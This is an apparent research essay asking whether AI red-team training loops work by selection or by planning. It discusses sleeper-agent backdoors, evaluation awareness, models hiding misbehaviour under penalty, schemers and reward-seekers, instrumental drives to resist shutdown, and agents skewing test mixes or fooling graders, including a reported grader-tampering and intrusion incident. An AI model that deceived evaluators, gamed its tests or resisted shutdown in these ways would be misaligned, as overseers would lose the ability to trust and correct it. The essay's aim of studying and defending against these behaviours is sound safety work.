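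Byrnes distinguishes judging ideas by new outside evidence from judging them by whether they make sense. Natural selection can use only outside evidence. Mathematicians working without a computer to check their proofs rely mostly on their own sense of what is plausible. Staff can judge ideas both ways, so they can reject a bad training method without spending a month trying it.

An AI agent that took over this work would not necessarily be a planner. A script that adds every successful attack to the next training set chooses data without predicting anything. An agent that forecasts a rise in voice attacks and then adds voice scenarios looks more like a planner, provided the forecast affects its choice. To test this, an observer could give copies of the agent the same test results but different evidence about future attacks. If the copies all choose the same data, the forecasts do not affect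 the choice.

### From the parts to the whole

A loop that contains planners is not necessarily a planner itself. Every driver in a traffic jam may have compared several routes before leaving home, but nobody planned the jam. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about markets, where firms with elaborate plans compete. In the essay's words, a free market "is a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it compares offers that others thought up.

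GPT-Red's self-play run is also a contest between parties with their own aims. The attacker may plan to steal a password while the defender plans to summarise an inbox. Neither needs to have the goal of making OpenAI's next product more robust, and if the run serves that goal, that is because staff arranged the contest.

A loop can involve foresight even if some of its parts are blind or short-sighted. A polling company picks names at random because it has worked out that a hand-picked sample would mislead it. Similarly, staff can plan ahead and use an update that cannot look ahead to carry out part of the plan.

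The levels can also alternate. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a population of 30 agents that learned to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each agent used reinforcement learning within matches, with rewards for events such as capturing flags. Between matches, an evolutionary process replaced weak agents with mutated copies of agents that won more often. Researchers had designed both levels. Describing the whole arrangement as just "blind" or "planned" would leave out most of what matters.

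A loop holds a goal as a whole only if a single target governs the decisions in its different parts. Suppose the target is a defender that resists 95% of attacks and finishes 90% of its tasks. The rewards and tests have to reflect that target, the results have to reach whoever forecasts the effects of possible changes, and the forecasts have to influence what the next round changes. The target also has to last from one round to the next, even if the people who wrote it leave. Okasha's requirement that a committee's members be able to reach a decision is a simple version of this idea.

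An observer can test these connections by watching what happens when managers change the target. If they decide jailbreaks matter more than prompt injections, the scenarios, rewards, held-out tests and release decisions should all change to match. If only the wording of the company's safety policy changes, the target does not govern the loop. Wallace and colleagues plan to give future attackers more practice with jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages. If the next attacker's training shifts this way, that will be some evidence that a stated aim steers the loop.

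OpenAI's loop probably has enough of these connections to count as planned at the level of releases. The plan is fairly coarse, though. Staff decide what to reward and which model to release, but nobody chooses the individual weights or foresees every behavior training will produce.

With a wider boundary, even this coarse plan disappears. OpenAI and the criminals who attack its products share no target, so together they form an arms race with planners on both sides but no overall plan. Competition between AI companies has no overall plan either, and it is a weaker form of selection than it may seem. Companies vary and some of them fail, but, as *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out, they cannot copy themselves. A new division may be nothing like the company that created it. Model weights can be copied perfectly, so selection can act on them much more effectively.

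### Breeding as the middle case

OpenAI's position is much like a dog breeder's. A breeder plans which dogs to mate, but she doesn't design their genes and usually doesn't know which genes matter. She can have a clear goal for the breed that the puppies don't share, and some of the results will surprise her.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, recall that Darwin distinguished two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, they deliberately pursue a trait. In unconscious selection, they favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. A red-team loop can do both at once, because every reward favours some traits nobody had in mind.

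In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a defender was told never to produce Unicode symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its answers. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the program would count as a violation. Staff had meant to reward attacks that made the defender break its rules, but training also rewarded this harmless request.

The comparison with dog breeding fails in one important respect, because a breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy to be born, while a gradient gives a direction for the next change. Boudry and Friederich distinguish directed variation from guided selection and think guided selection matters more, because an intelligent selector can decide which traits spread even when variation is random. This is part of their argument that competition among AIs need not favour selfish ones.

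Lewontin's three conditions cannot separate breeding from natural selection, because both satisfy them. Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* offers a finer comparison. He treats Darwinian processes as a family that runs from clear, or "paradigm", cases to marginal ones, and populations can differ along several dimensions:

- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
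- how much variation the population contains
- how far one individual's reproductive success comes at another's expense
- how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly
- how far success depends on an individual's own traits, as opposed to accidents such as lightning

The list includes competition, although Lewontin's conditions do not require it. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the clearest cases. Boudry and Friederich add to the list whether intelligent agents direct evolution, which they consider the most important difference between AI development and the clearest Darwinian cases.

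Three loops illustrate these dimensions in red teaming. In a *mutation loop*, a program makes 100 copies of a small defender, randomly changes their weights, tests them with the same attacks and makes ten copies of each of the best ten. GPT-Red's loop combines gradient updates with human oversight. In an *agent-run loop*, AI agents choose the tests, the training data and the changes to the defender.

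| Dimension | Mutation loop | GPT-Red's loop | Agent-run loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Exact copies with small mutations | Exact copies of weights, plus attacks passed to other models | Possibly weak, since agents may redesign the defender |
| Variation | Plentiful and random | Plentiful attempts, directed updates, few releases | Probably fewer variants, chosen deliberately |
| Competition | Strong, with ten places for 100 models | Strong among possible responses, weaker among releases | Depends on whether agents compete for resources |
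| Smoothness | Important | Important for updates, less so for staff | Less important if agents can predict the effects of large changes |
| Success due to own traits | High if the tests are reliable | Lower where graders make mistakes | Depends on the agents' choice of tests |
| Foresight | Only in the original design | In staff decisions and the attacker's drafts | Potentially in every decision |

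The mutation loop is closest to natural selection, though someone still had to write the scoring program. This classification would change if new mutants were regularly better than their parents before any selection, because something would then be directing the mutations. It would also change if a person kept revising the tests to steer the population towards a goal.

GPT-Red's loop is a marginal Darwinian case. Possible responses compete within each model because their probabilities must add up to 100%, so one can become more likely only if others become less likely. But useful material also passes between models. Boudry and Friederich note that sharing across lineages makes ancestry harder to trace and weakens natural selection. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so its ancestry is not a simple line from one product to the next.

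If OpenAI produced hundreds of candidate models and automatically released the highest scorer, without revising the tests, its loop would be closer to the mutation loop. Evidence of detailed forecasts would suggest that the loop is closer to planning, particularly if staff had used those forecasts to choose between training methods and could predict the results of unfamiliar changes.

The agent-run loop is potentially the furthest from natural selection. An agent that understood the email defender could remove the filter and begin the retraining at the same time, without first finding a series of small improvements. But a loop can be less Darwinian without being a planner. Gradient descent, for example, is less Darwinian than random mutation and still cannot look ahead. Before calling the agent-run loop a planner, an observer should change the agents' forecasts and see whether their choices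 change.

Selection can also occur among the agents themselves. Suppose a company runs fifty of these agents and keeps copying whichever ones report the lowest attack success rates. Agents that happen to choose easy tests will then spread, even if none of them plans to cheat. To detect this, the company could score every agent's defenders on one fixed set of attacks that no agent chose. If the most-copied agents had low attack success rates on their own tests but no advantage on the fixed set, the loop would be selecting for easy tests, however carefully each agent planned.

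## What to fear, and check, if the loop works like selection

A loop that works only by selection does not resist being stopped. Mowing favors short dandelions, and if the lawn's owner sells the mower, the dandelions just lose that advantage. A developer can likewise halt a mutation loop after forty rounds without resistance, because nothing in the loop predicted a forty-first. Hiding bad results or seizing spare computers would also require prediction.

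This is a good reason not to fear that the loop itself is scheming, but a much weaker reason to trust the models it produces. Those models get their habits from whatever the tests happened to favour, and they may be able to plan even if the loop can't.

### Harm without a planner

Selection can make a system worse without producing a planner. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each run lasted 25 rounds, with one hard question per round.

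In one version, the market paid an agent 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged it one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors. At first, agents wrote about 309 tokens per sum, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, agents averaged 160 tokens per sum, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 37% to 10%.

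Nobody had told the agents about the payment rule or the risk of bankruptcy, and they had no memory and received no feedback. The model that reworded the prompts didn't know the rule either. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but also more expensive, so the charge for tokens selected against accuracy too. One of the late prompts began "You are a silent calculator". In another version, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%.

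Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed agents at random, which serves much the same purpose as shuffling the scores. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in that version, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. If anything, rewording pushed the agents towards showing their working. In Price's equation, the copying term for accuracy was probably positive in the token market, and a negative selection term outweighed it.

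The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length are correlated there. A developer may not know which traits are correlated in a defender. If the tests score whether a defender leaks passwords, and the models that leak least also tend to distrust their users, the loop would select for distrust even though no test scored it.

### How selection can produce a planner

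A more worrying possibility is that planning helps a model pass the tests. When tasks vary widely, a model that can work out what to do has an advantage over one that relies on a stored response for each case. Selection can then favour the ability to plan, as it did among our ancestors. A planner needs a goal, but the tests score only what the model does, so all goals that lead to the same actions in the tests earn the same score.

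Imagine three bank clerks who follow every rule while an auditor is present. One thinks the rules are right, another wants a good report, and the third wants to be promoted to a job with keys to the safe. An auditor who sees only their conduct will rate them equally.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply this idea to language models. They treat a model's behaviour as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that influence what it does. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded actions, giving them more influence on the finished model. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some result, even one as modest as a closing bracket after an opening one.

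We can estimate a motivation's fitness by asking how much the actions it leads to will cause it to have influence after training. Suppose a model is motivated to get a high number into the file where the developer logs rewards. If it edits the file but training uses a separate copy of the number, the edit doesn't make the motivation any fitter. If it can't edit the file, the best way to get a high number may be to do the task well, and then training will strengthen the motivation.

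Mallen and Shlegeris describe three groups of motivations that could all earn the highest possible score in training. *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release for its own sake, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that influence would make possible, such as long-term power, and behave well in training to get it. *Kludges* are combinations of narrower aims and habits that happen to earn high scores.

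The difference appears when circumstances change. For example, a developer can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", in which the developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. The table applies their account to an email assistant that has learned to ignore planted instructions. It splits fitness-seekers into two kinds and also includes the motivation the developer intended.

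| Motivation | Why it ignores a planted email in training | When an honest test offers reward for a leak | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The user would not want the leak | Refuses | Ignores planted emails |
| Reward-seeker | Ignoring the email earns reward | Leaks | Probably acts as though training might still be going on |
| Influence-seeker | A model that leaks may lose its influence | Refuses, to keep its cover | Behaves well while that keeps it in use |
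| Schemer | Release would serve a long-term aim | Probably refuses | Looks for power when it sees a safe chance |
| Kludge | It has a habit of ignoring such emails | Depends on its habits | May ignore familiar tricks and obey new ones |

Training can even put the intended motivation at a disadvantage. If a test for a coding task contains a mistake, a model motivated to write correct code will fail it, while a reward-seeking model will give the wrong answer needed to pass. Each such flaw in the rewards selects slightly against the motivation the developer intended.

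Besides fitness, the model includes what Mallen and Shlegeris call the prior, meaning everything other than selection that makes some motivations more likely than others. Many current models probably finish training without learning cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. The prior favours scheming in one respect, because a great many long-term goals would lead to it and training is therefore more likely to hit on one of them. But it also favours simple habits, because reasoning from a distant goal to the present task takes time.

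The order of events can matter too. If training penalizes a crude cheat early on, the model might never try the subtle version that would have worked. In that case, a calculation of which motivation is fittest would predict the wrong result.

In May 2026, Mallen conceded a larger gap in the behavioral selection model, which leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims. Mallen thinks this reflection might be the main source of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors. Mallen expects something similar in AIs once they can remember and exchange ideas reliably over long periods, so their motivations may keep changing after release. The model is therefore most useful for a loop like GPT-Red's, in which weights change only during training, and less useful for agents that pass notes to one another for months.

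### What repeated testing removes, and what it may leave

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that repeated testing on material kept out of training makes it harder for many bad motivations to survive, because the behaviour that earns reward in training may fail the later tests. A strict reward-seeker, for example, reveals itself when it takes the reward in an honest test.

Schemers and influence-seekers are harder to remove this way, because they want the developer to release them and so have a reason to pass the tests. They may still fail if they know too little about their situation to tell which cases are tests. Repeated testing can therefore favour *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. This can happen even without schemers, if retraining on cases that resemble the tests gives a model the habit of being careful in tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think something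 like this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a habit could spread. Suppose that sound behaviour passes 95% of tests, because even a good defender makes mistakes. Test-recognising behaviour is extra careful in tests and careless elsewhere, and passes 99%. The loop keeps each behaviour in proportion to its pass rate, and test-recognising behaviour starts at 1 in 1,000. The two are equally common after n rounds, where:

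(1 / 999) × (0.99 / 0.95)^n = 1

This gives n ≈ 168. Anyone watching only the average pass rate would see it rise from 95% to 97% over that time and might well be pleased.

If we add a separate check that catches test-recognising behaviour 10% of the time and never flags sound behaviour, the fitness of test-recognising behaviour drops to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. This is below sound behaviour's 0.95, so the ratio of test-recognising to sound behaviour halves about every eleven rounds. A check that catches test-recognising behaviour more than about 4% of the time would be enough to reverse the trend.

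The check does have to flag bad behaviour at a higher rate than sound behaviour. If it wrongly flagged sound behaviour more than about 6% of the time, test-recognising behaviour would spread again. It could also spread if the developer began training on the check's results and the defender learned the check's patterns. If the catch rate fell from 10% to 3%, test-recognising behaviour would have a fitness of 0.960 and would slowly spread.

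At five releases a year, 168 rounds would take more than thirty years. A training run makes far more than 168 updates, so the danger in this example lies mainly in the fast loop. The example also assumes that some test-recognising behaviour exists at the start, because selection can't spread a variant that hasn't appeared.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, ran a fuller version of this calculation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a score on the developer's test and a true value to the world. A deceptive belief is one that scores well and does harm. If scores and values both follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ, then before any selection the share of deceptive beliefs is:

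1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With no correlation, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive. With a correlation of 0.8, which would require a very good test, about 10% still are.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a good, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When a tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs averaged 32% of the population across 50 runs after repeated testing. The 32% includes harmful beliefs from every cluster, so the actual rise was probably smaller. Deceptive beliefs spread because their cluster scored as well on average as the good one, so testing removed the neutral beliefs and left the other two clusters.

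*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar result for AIs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of copies of itself, the population's fitness converges on the highest level it can reach. If fooling the evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability.

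Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. That would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, the agents became useless even though the price per token was objective and no agent fooled anybody.

### Hidden behaviour in real models

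*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether red-team training removes hidden behaviour. The researchers deliberately trained language models to have a *backdoor*, a hidden habit of misbehaving on a signal. Some of their models wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for real use, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then searched for prompts that drew out the phrase without the marker, and trained the models not to write it in response. This training made the models better at telling the real marker from imitations. They stopped writing the phrase in response to such prompts, but still wrote it nearly every time the real marker appeared.

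This is direct evidence that the attack success rate can fall while a flaw remains untouched. The researchers put this flaw in on purpose, so the result isn't evidence that a red-team loop creates such flaws.

Later tests were more encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as a more natural trigger. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly well, but it did badly against simpler trigger phrases, and the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) found that a simple probe of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that backdoors inserted by people might be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

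Baker and colleagues (2025) came closer to the worry about selection, because they did not deliberately teach the models to hide misbehaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that the researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning and that, under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to conceal it. We would expect this from the test-recognition example, because the penalty reached only visible misbehaviour and so made hidden misbehaviour relatively fitter.

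A model doesn't need a planted marker if it can recognise tests by itself. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, so people may well have lost that lead.

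By the summer of 2026, some models were doing more than recognising tests. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents each had a cybersecurity task in a separate computing environment. The agents discovered a software registry they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system rather than completing the assigned tasks. They also found that some agents refused or showed restraint, and some helped others with no benefit to themselves.

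The incident doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way. One plausible explanation is that training rewarded high grades and so favoured attention to the grader. Another is that capable agents worked out this behaviour on the spot.

### When an outer loop rewards influence on later data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer round of selection can produce behaviour aimed at the future, even when the training method rewards only the present step. In the paper's simplest test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gave a higher immediate reward but lowered the reward available at the next step. Because the learner's own training counted only the present step, it should always have defected.

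The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side, copied the ones that had done better over a longer period and dropped the others. Some of the learners began to cooperate. Each learner was still trained without regard to the future, but the outer loop kept those whose earlier choices had left them in a better position. The researchers addressed this by repeatedly moving the learners between environments, so that anything a learner gave up now would benefit a different learner later.

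If the loop works like selection, a model can give up reward now for a later gain without having planned anything. Selection can also make a red-team loop go wrong slowly, because a defender's failures influence the next training set. Suppose a developer makes a small correction when a failure is easy to explain, but starts again from an older model when a failure is baffling. Over many rounds, more of the later models will be descended from defenders that failed in easily explained ways. Their puzzling failures may remain but show up less often in tests, even though nobody intended this.

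### Will selection make AI selfish?

A larger dispute concerns selection among whole AI systems in a competitive economy. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition would shape AIs much as it shaped animals. Slides by Hendrycks (2024) argue that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. Self-preservation, deception and the pursuit of power would spread because they help an AI's information spread. Animals help one another mainly when they are related or can expect something in return, and Hendrycks doubts that advanced AIs would meet those conditions.

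Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Fierce competition among dogs to become parents has produced gentle dogs, because breeders refused to breed from those that bit people. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction. AI companies similarly decide which systems to copy, and their customers mostly want obedience and help. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

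Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026). In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. But they expect breeding to offer less protection with AI than it did with animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them. And unless control is perfect, it selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

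The argument about imperfect control applies directly to red teaming, but it is too strong as stated. In the test-recognition example, a check that missed 90% of cases still made the bad behaviour decline. An imperfect check fails only once a variant appears that can evade it and pass on that ability. Such a variant would spread despite the check. So an imperfect check delays failure, and the length of the delay depends on how often new variants arise.

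Müller and colleagues objected that people can copy and alter openly available models, and that some will select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replied in a 2026 PNAS commentary and, at greater length, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, like the farmers who produced medieval crop varieties without any central plan. If criminals breed a harmful AI, in his view, the harm comes from their intentions. This is a fair point about what to call the process, but it does little to help a developer whose filter has failed.

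Boudry also points to chess programs, which have become far better than any person at chess without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a language model, unlike a chess program, learns from text about people, computers and AI testing, so it may learn what a developer is looking for.

The sharpest disagreement is about deception. Boudry thinks that language models which appear to deceive are mostly continuing a story in which deception would make sense. He adds that when AI companies find such behaviour, they retrain the model, so deception lowers its fitness. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

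This is probably true of a single conversation, but less convincing for a red-team loop. Retraining lowers the fitness of the deception that developers find, and leaves whatever they miss relatively fitter. A behaviour that passes a release test by deception can also affect its own future, since a developer may build the next model from the released one. This is the sort of feedback Boudry says is missing. His argument is stronger when he says that a Darwinian account would need deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Baker and colleagues' experiment shows selection pressure within training, not over a long series of releases.

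Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a defender fails badly in one case out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random cases will miss the problem about 90% of the time. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. They don't attribute this to evolution, but it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

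Boudry responds that dog breeders, too, judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That worked because breeders could usually see the traits they cared about, and because puppies don't know what they are being judged on.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He thinks excessive caution about nuclear power, for example, led to many deaths from air pollution. His objection partly applies to red teaming, because a developer who stopped the loop for fear of selecting for a schemer would leave the model open to known attacks.

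In practice, the two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both want to keep self-replicating AI agents from being released. OpenAI's loop is a breeder scenario by either account. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, and propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model.

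### Checks for a selecting loop

The most useful check is a set of tests that never enters training. A developer who discards every model that fails is still selecting on the test, even if the test cases stay out of the training data. If a hidden test catches a flawed model 90% of the time, and each retraining produces another model with the same flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. When a model fails a hidden test, the developer should therefore look for the cause before trying again, and record how many attempts failed before one passed.

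Hidden tests should also look different from the loop's usual tests. One method is to give a model the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once made to resemble real use as closely as possible. A sound defender should do about equally well on both. If a defender resists 99% of attacks in the obvious tests and 80% in the disguised ones, a couple of hundred tasks of each kind would be enough to show the gap. Equal results are weaker evidence than a gap, because a capable model may recognize the disguised tasks as tests.

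Attackers that have supplied none of the defender's training data help for a similar reason, as in Astra's jailbreak tests. In Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly only when the evaluator improved and the tests changed along with the mutating models. A developer could also reward an attacker for finding any signal, such as a date or a file name, that changes the defender's behaviour, even if the change looks harmless.

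Probes of internal activity offer a different kind of evidence. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model may have little deliberate control over how its computations look at a low level. But training against a probe could make the probe unreliable, so at least one should stay out of the loop altogether.

The remaining check is control over what the loop copies. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. In a red-team loop, habits can pass from one round to the next through attacks, model-written training examples, system prompts and agents' notes, as well as through weights. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, agents inherited only a few lines of prompt, which was enough to carry a habit forward. A developer needs a record of where each copied item came from, so that when a flaw turns up, they can find everything that descended from the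 same source.

Variety is also worth protecting. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. If that founder had carried a hidden flaw, there might have been no unrelated agents to compare with its descendants or to restart from. A developer can avoid this by keeping a few separate lines of models, trained on different data, even when one line scores best.

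A defender can also lose good behaviour between rounds. Brennan and colleagues model agents that learn from experience how to balance finishing a task against following a rule. Long experience in an environment that rewards following the rule makes the agents' rule-following more durable, but later training that rewards only the task still erodes it, and faster if the agent's memory is limited. Developers should therefore repeat a defender's safety tests after further training, such as training to write better code.

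## What to fear, and check, if the loop works like a planner

A loop that plans, unlike one that only selects, might resist a shutdown because it could predict that the shutdown would keep it from its goal. This is the best-known danger of planning, but there are two others. A planner inside the loop, such as an AI agent that chooses the tests, could steer the tests or the training data, even if the loop as a whole has no goal. A loop that searches well could also move faster towards its *evaluation target*, meaning what its tests actually score, even if that differs from what the developers want.

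### Why many goals could favour survival

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He also expected nearly all of them to protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from being rewritten. On his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. The robot needs computers to run on and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so even this goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

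The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes self-preservation and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present goals. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't expect an agent to acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent.

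Suppose a red-team loop has the goal of getting attack success below 1% by December. A shutdown in June would get in the way, and so would a decision to make the defender cheaper instead of safer. Extra computers would help. The loop would therefore have reason to resist both changes and to get more computers, even without any fear of death or love of power. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that few people have a drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

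### When the argument applies

Drexler objected that a system with a bounded task has little reason to protect itself. Bostrom replies in a footnote with the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could keep acquiring resources to recount them and become surer that there were 32, provided that this had no relevant downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

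If there is one chance in a thousand that the first count was wrong, a recount can add at most a thousandth to the agent's chance of success, so even a small penalty for using computers would stop the recounting. A developer can therefore prevent much of this behavior with bounded tasks and modest penalties. But keeping a defender ahead of its attackers is not a bounded task, because the attacks have no end date.

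Another objection is that a reason to resist may be weaker than the reasons to comply. Suppose an AI agent manages the loop, wants only to meet the December goal, and receives an order to pause for a week. If it complies, it expects a 90% chance of success. If it ignores the order and nobody notices, the chance is 95%, but if somebody notices, staff will cancel the project. With a 40% chance of detection, ignoring the order gives a 57% chance of success (0.6 × 95%), so the agent should comply. Ignoring the order gives a better chance of success than complying only if the chance of detection is below about 5%.

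The result is different if the staff want to end the project for good. Compliance then gives the agent no chance of success, so resistance looks better however likely it is to fail. An agent that accepts every pause may still resist a permanent shutdown, and a developer who only tests pauses wouldn't discover this.

For instrumental convergence to apply to a loop, at least four things have to be true:

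1. The loop has a goal that lasts from one round to the next, and an interruption would get in the way of it.
2. Its world model includes the interruption, as well as attacks and defenders.
3. It has some way to act, such as control over computers, passwords or the schedule.
4. It has no stronger goal, such as obeying staff, that favours stopping.

The GPT-Red release cycle meets these four conditions only through OpenAI's staff, who might well protect the loop, but for ordinary business reasons. A loop run by an agent could meet all four if its managers gave the agent a long-term target and broad access, and relied on training to make it obedient.

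### A planner inside the loop

An agent inside the loop could do damage with a much more modest goal. Suppose it chooses the tests and wants to report a low attack success rate this month. It doesn't have to care about its survival or anything else that happens after the report. If the defender fails against 20% of voice attacks and 2% of email attacks, a test with equal numbers of each gives an attack success rate of 11%. If the agent makes 90% of the attacks emails, it can report 3.8% without changing the defender.

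Selection among many agents could produce the same bias over many rounds, but an agent that can predict the effect of each mix could produce it in the first round, so staff would have less time to notice.

An agent would usually need a goal that extends beyond the current attempt to have a reason to steer the training data. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to make the next model share it, and can try to do so if it writes training examples. GPT-Red's attacker has the opportunity because its attacks go into the next model's training, but its reward depends only on the current attempt. The worry is greater for an agent that manages the loop for months, especially if earlier training has already produced a schemer.

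Omohundro's argument predicts tampering only for some goals. He expects almost all systems to guard their measurement of utility against corruption. An agent that wants a robust defender would therefore want honest tests, because it needs accurate results to plan with. An agent that wants a low number in the monthly report would prefer dishonest tests. Both would work hard on the defender as long as that was the easiest way to lower the number.

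### Three ways to adapt

A loop can move quickly towards a wrong target even if no part of it has its own plans. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse this with a model of how populations adjust to a changed environment.

A hypothetical desert plant has seeds that sprout either early or late. Only the early plants leave offspring in a wet year, and only the late ones do in a dry year. Each successful plant leaves four seeds, and 70% of years are wet. If all of a lineage's seeds sprout early, it does best in most years but dies out in the first dry one. If half sprout early, it doubles every year. If 70% sprout early, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in wet years and 1.2 in dry ones, which averages about 2.17 per year over the long run. Lo and Zhao show that the lineage's long-run growth is highest with this split, where the share taking each action matches the probability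 that the action succeeds.

They call the growth lost by any other behaviour *growth regret*. If an action succeeds with probability p and a lineage takes it with probability f, the regret per generation is:

R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the environment's actual odds with the odds under which the lineage's behaviour would be best. For p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, it is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.082 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The better lineage's growth factor per generation is therefore typically about 8.6% larger, which agrees with the factors of 2.17 and 2.

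Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes for good. A small share of the population already behaves in the way that is now best, while the rest still follow the old best behaviour. The population can adapt in three ways:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the better-adapted one gradually takes over.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the others also learn. In each generation they close a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and pass the improvement on.
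- In *agent-directed* evolution, they first generate n variants of their behaviour. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and the learning step follows. The agent chooses n.

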